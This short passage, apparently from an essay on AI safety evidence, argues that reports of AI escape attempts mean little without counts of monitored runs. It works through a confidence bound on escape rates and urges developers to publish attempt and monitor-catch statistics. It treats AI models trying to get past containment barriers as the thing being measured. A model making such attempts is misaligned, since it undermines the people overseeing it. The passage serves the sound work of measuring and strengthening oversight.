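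People rarely write technical reports about a model that tried to get past a barrier, failed and went back to its task. Without the number of runs in which the barriers held, we can't calculate how often they fail. Two escapes in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while two in 100 million would suggest that the barriers usually work.

Even a long record without escapes would not rule out many future ones. If a developer completed 10,000 independent runs without an escape, it could be 95% confident only that the chance of an escape was below about 3 in 10,000 per run. At that rate, a million runs could still produce about 300 escapes. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every escape and that future models behave like past ones. Developers could make the record much more useful by publishing how many runs they monitored, how many attempts their barriers blocked, and how often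 their monitors caught staged escapes.
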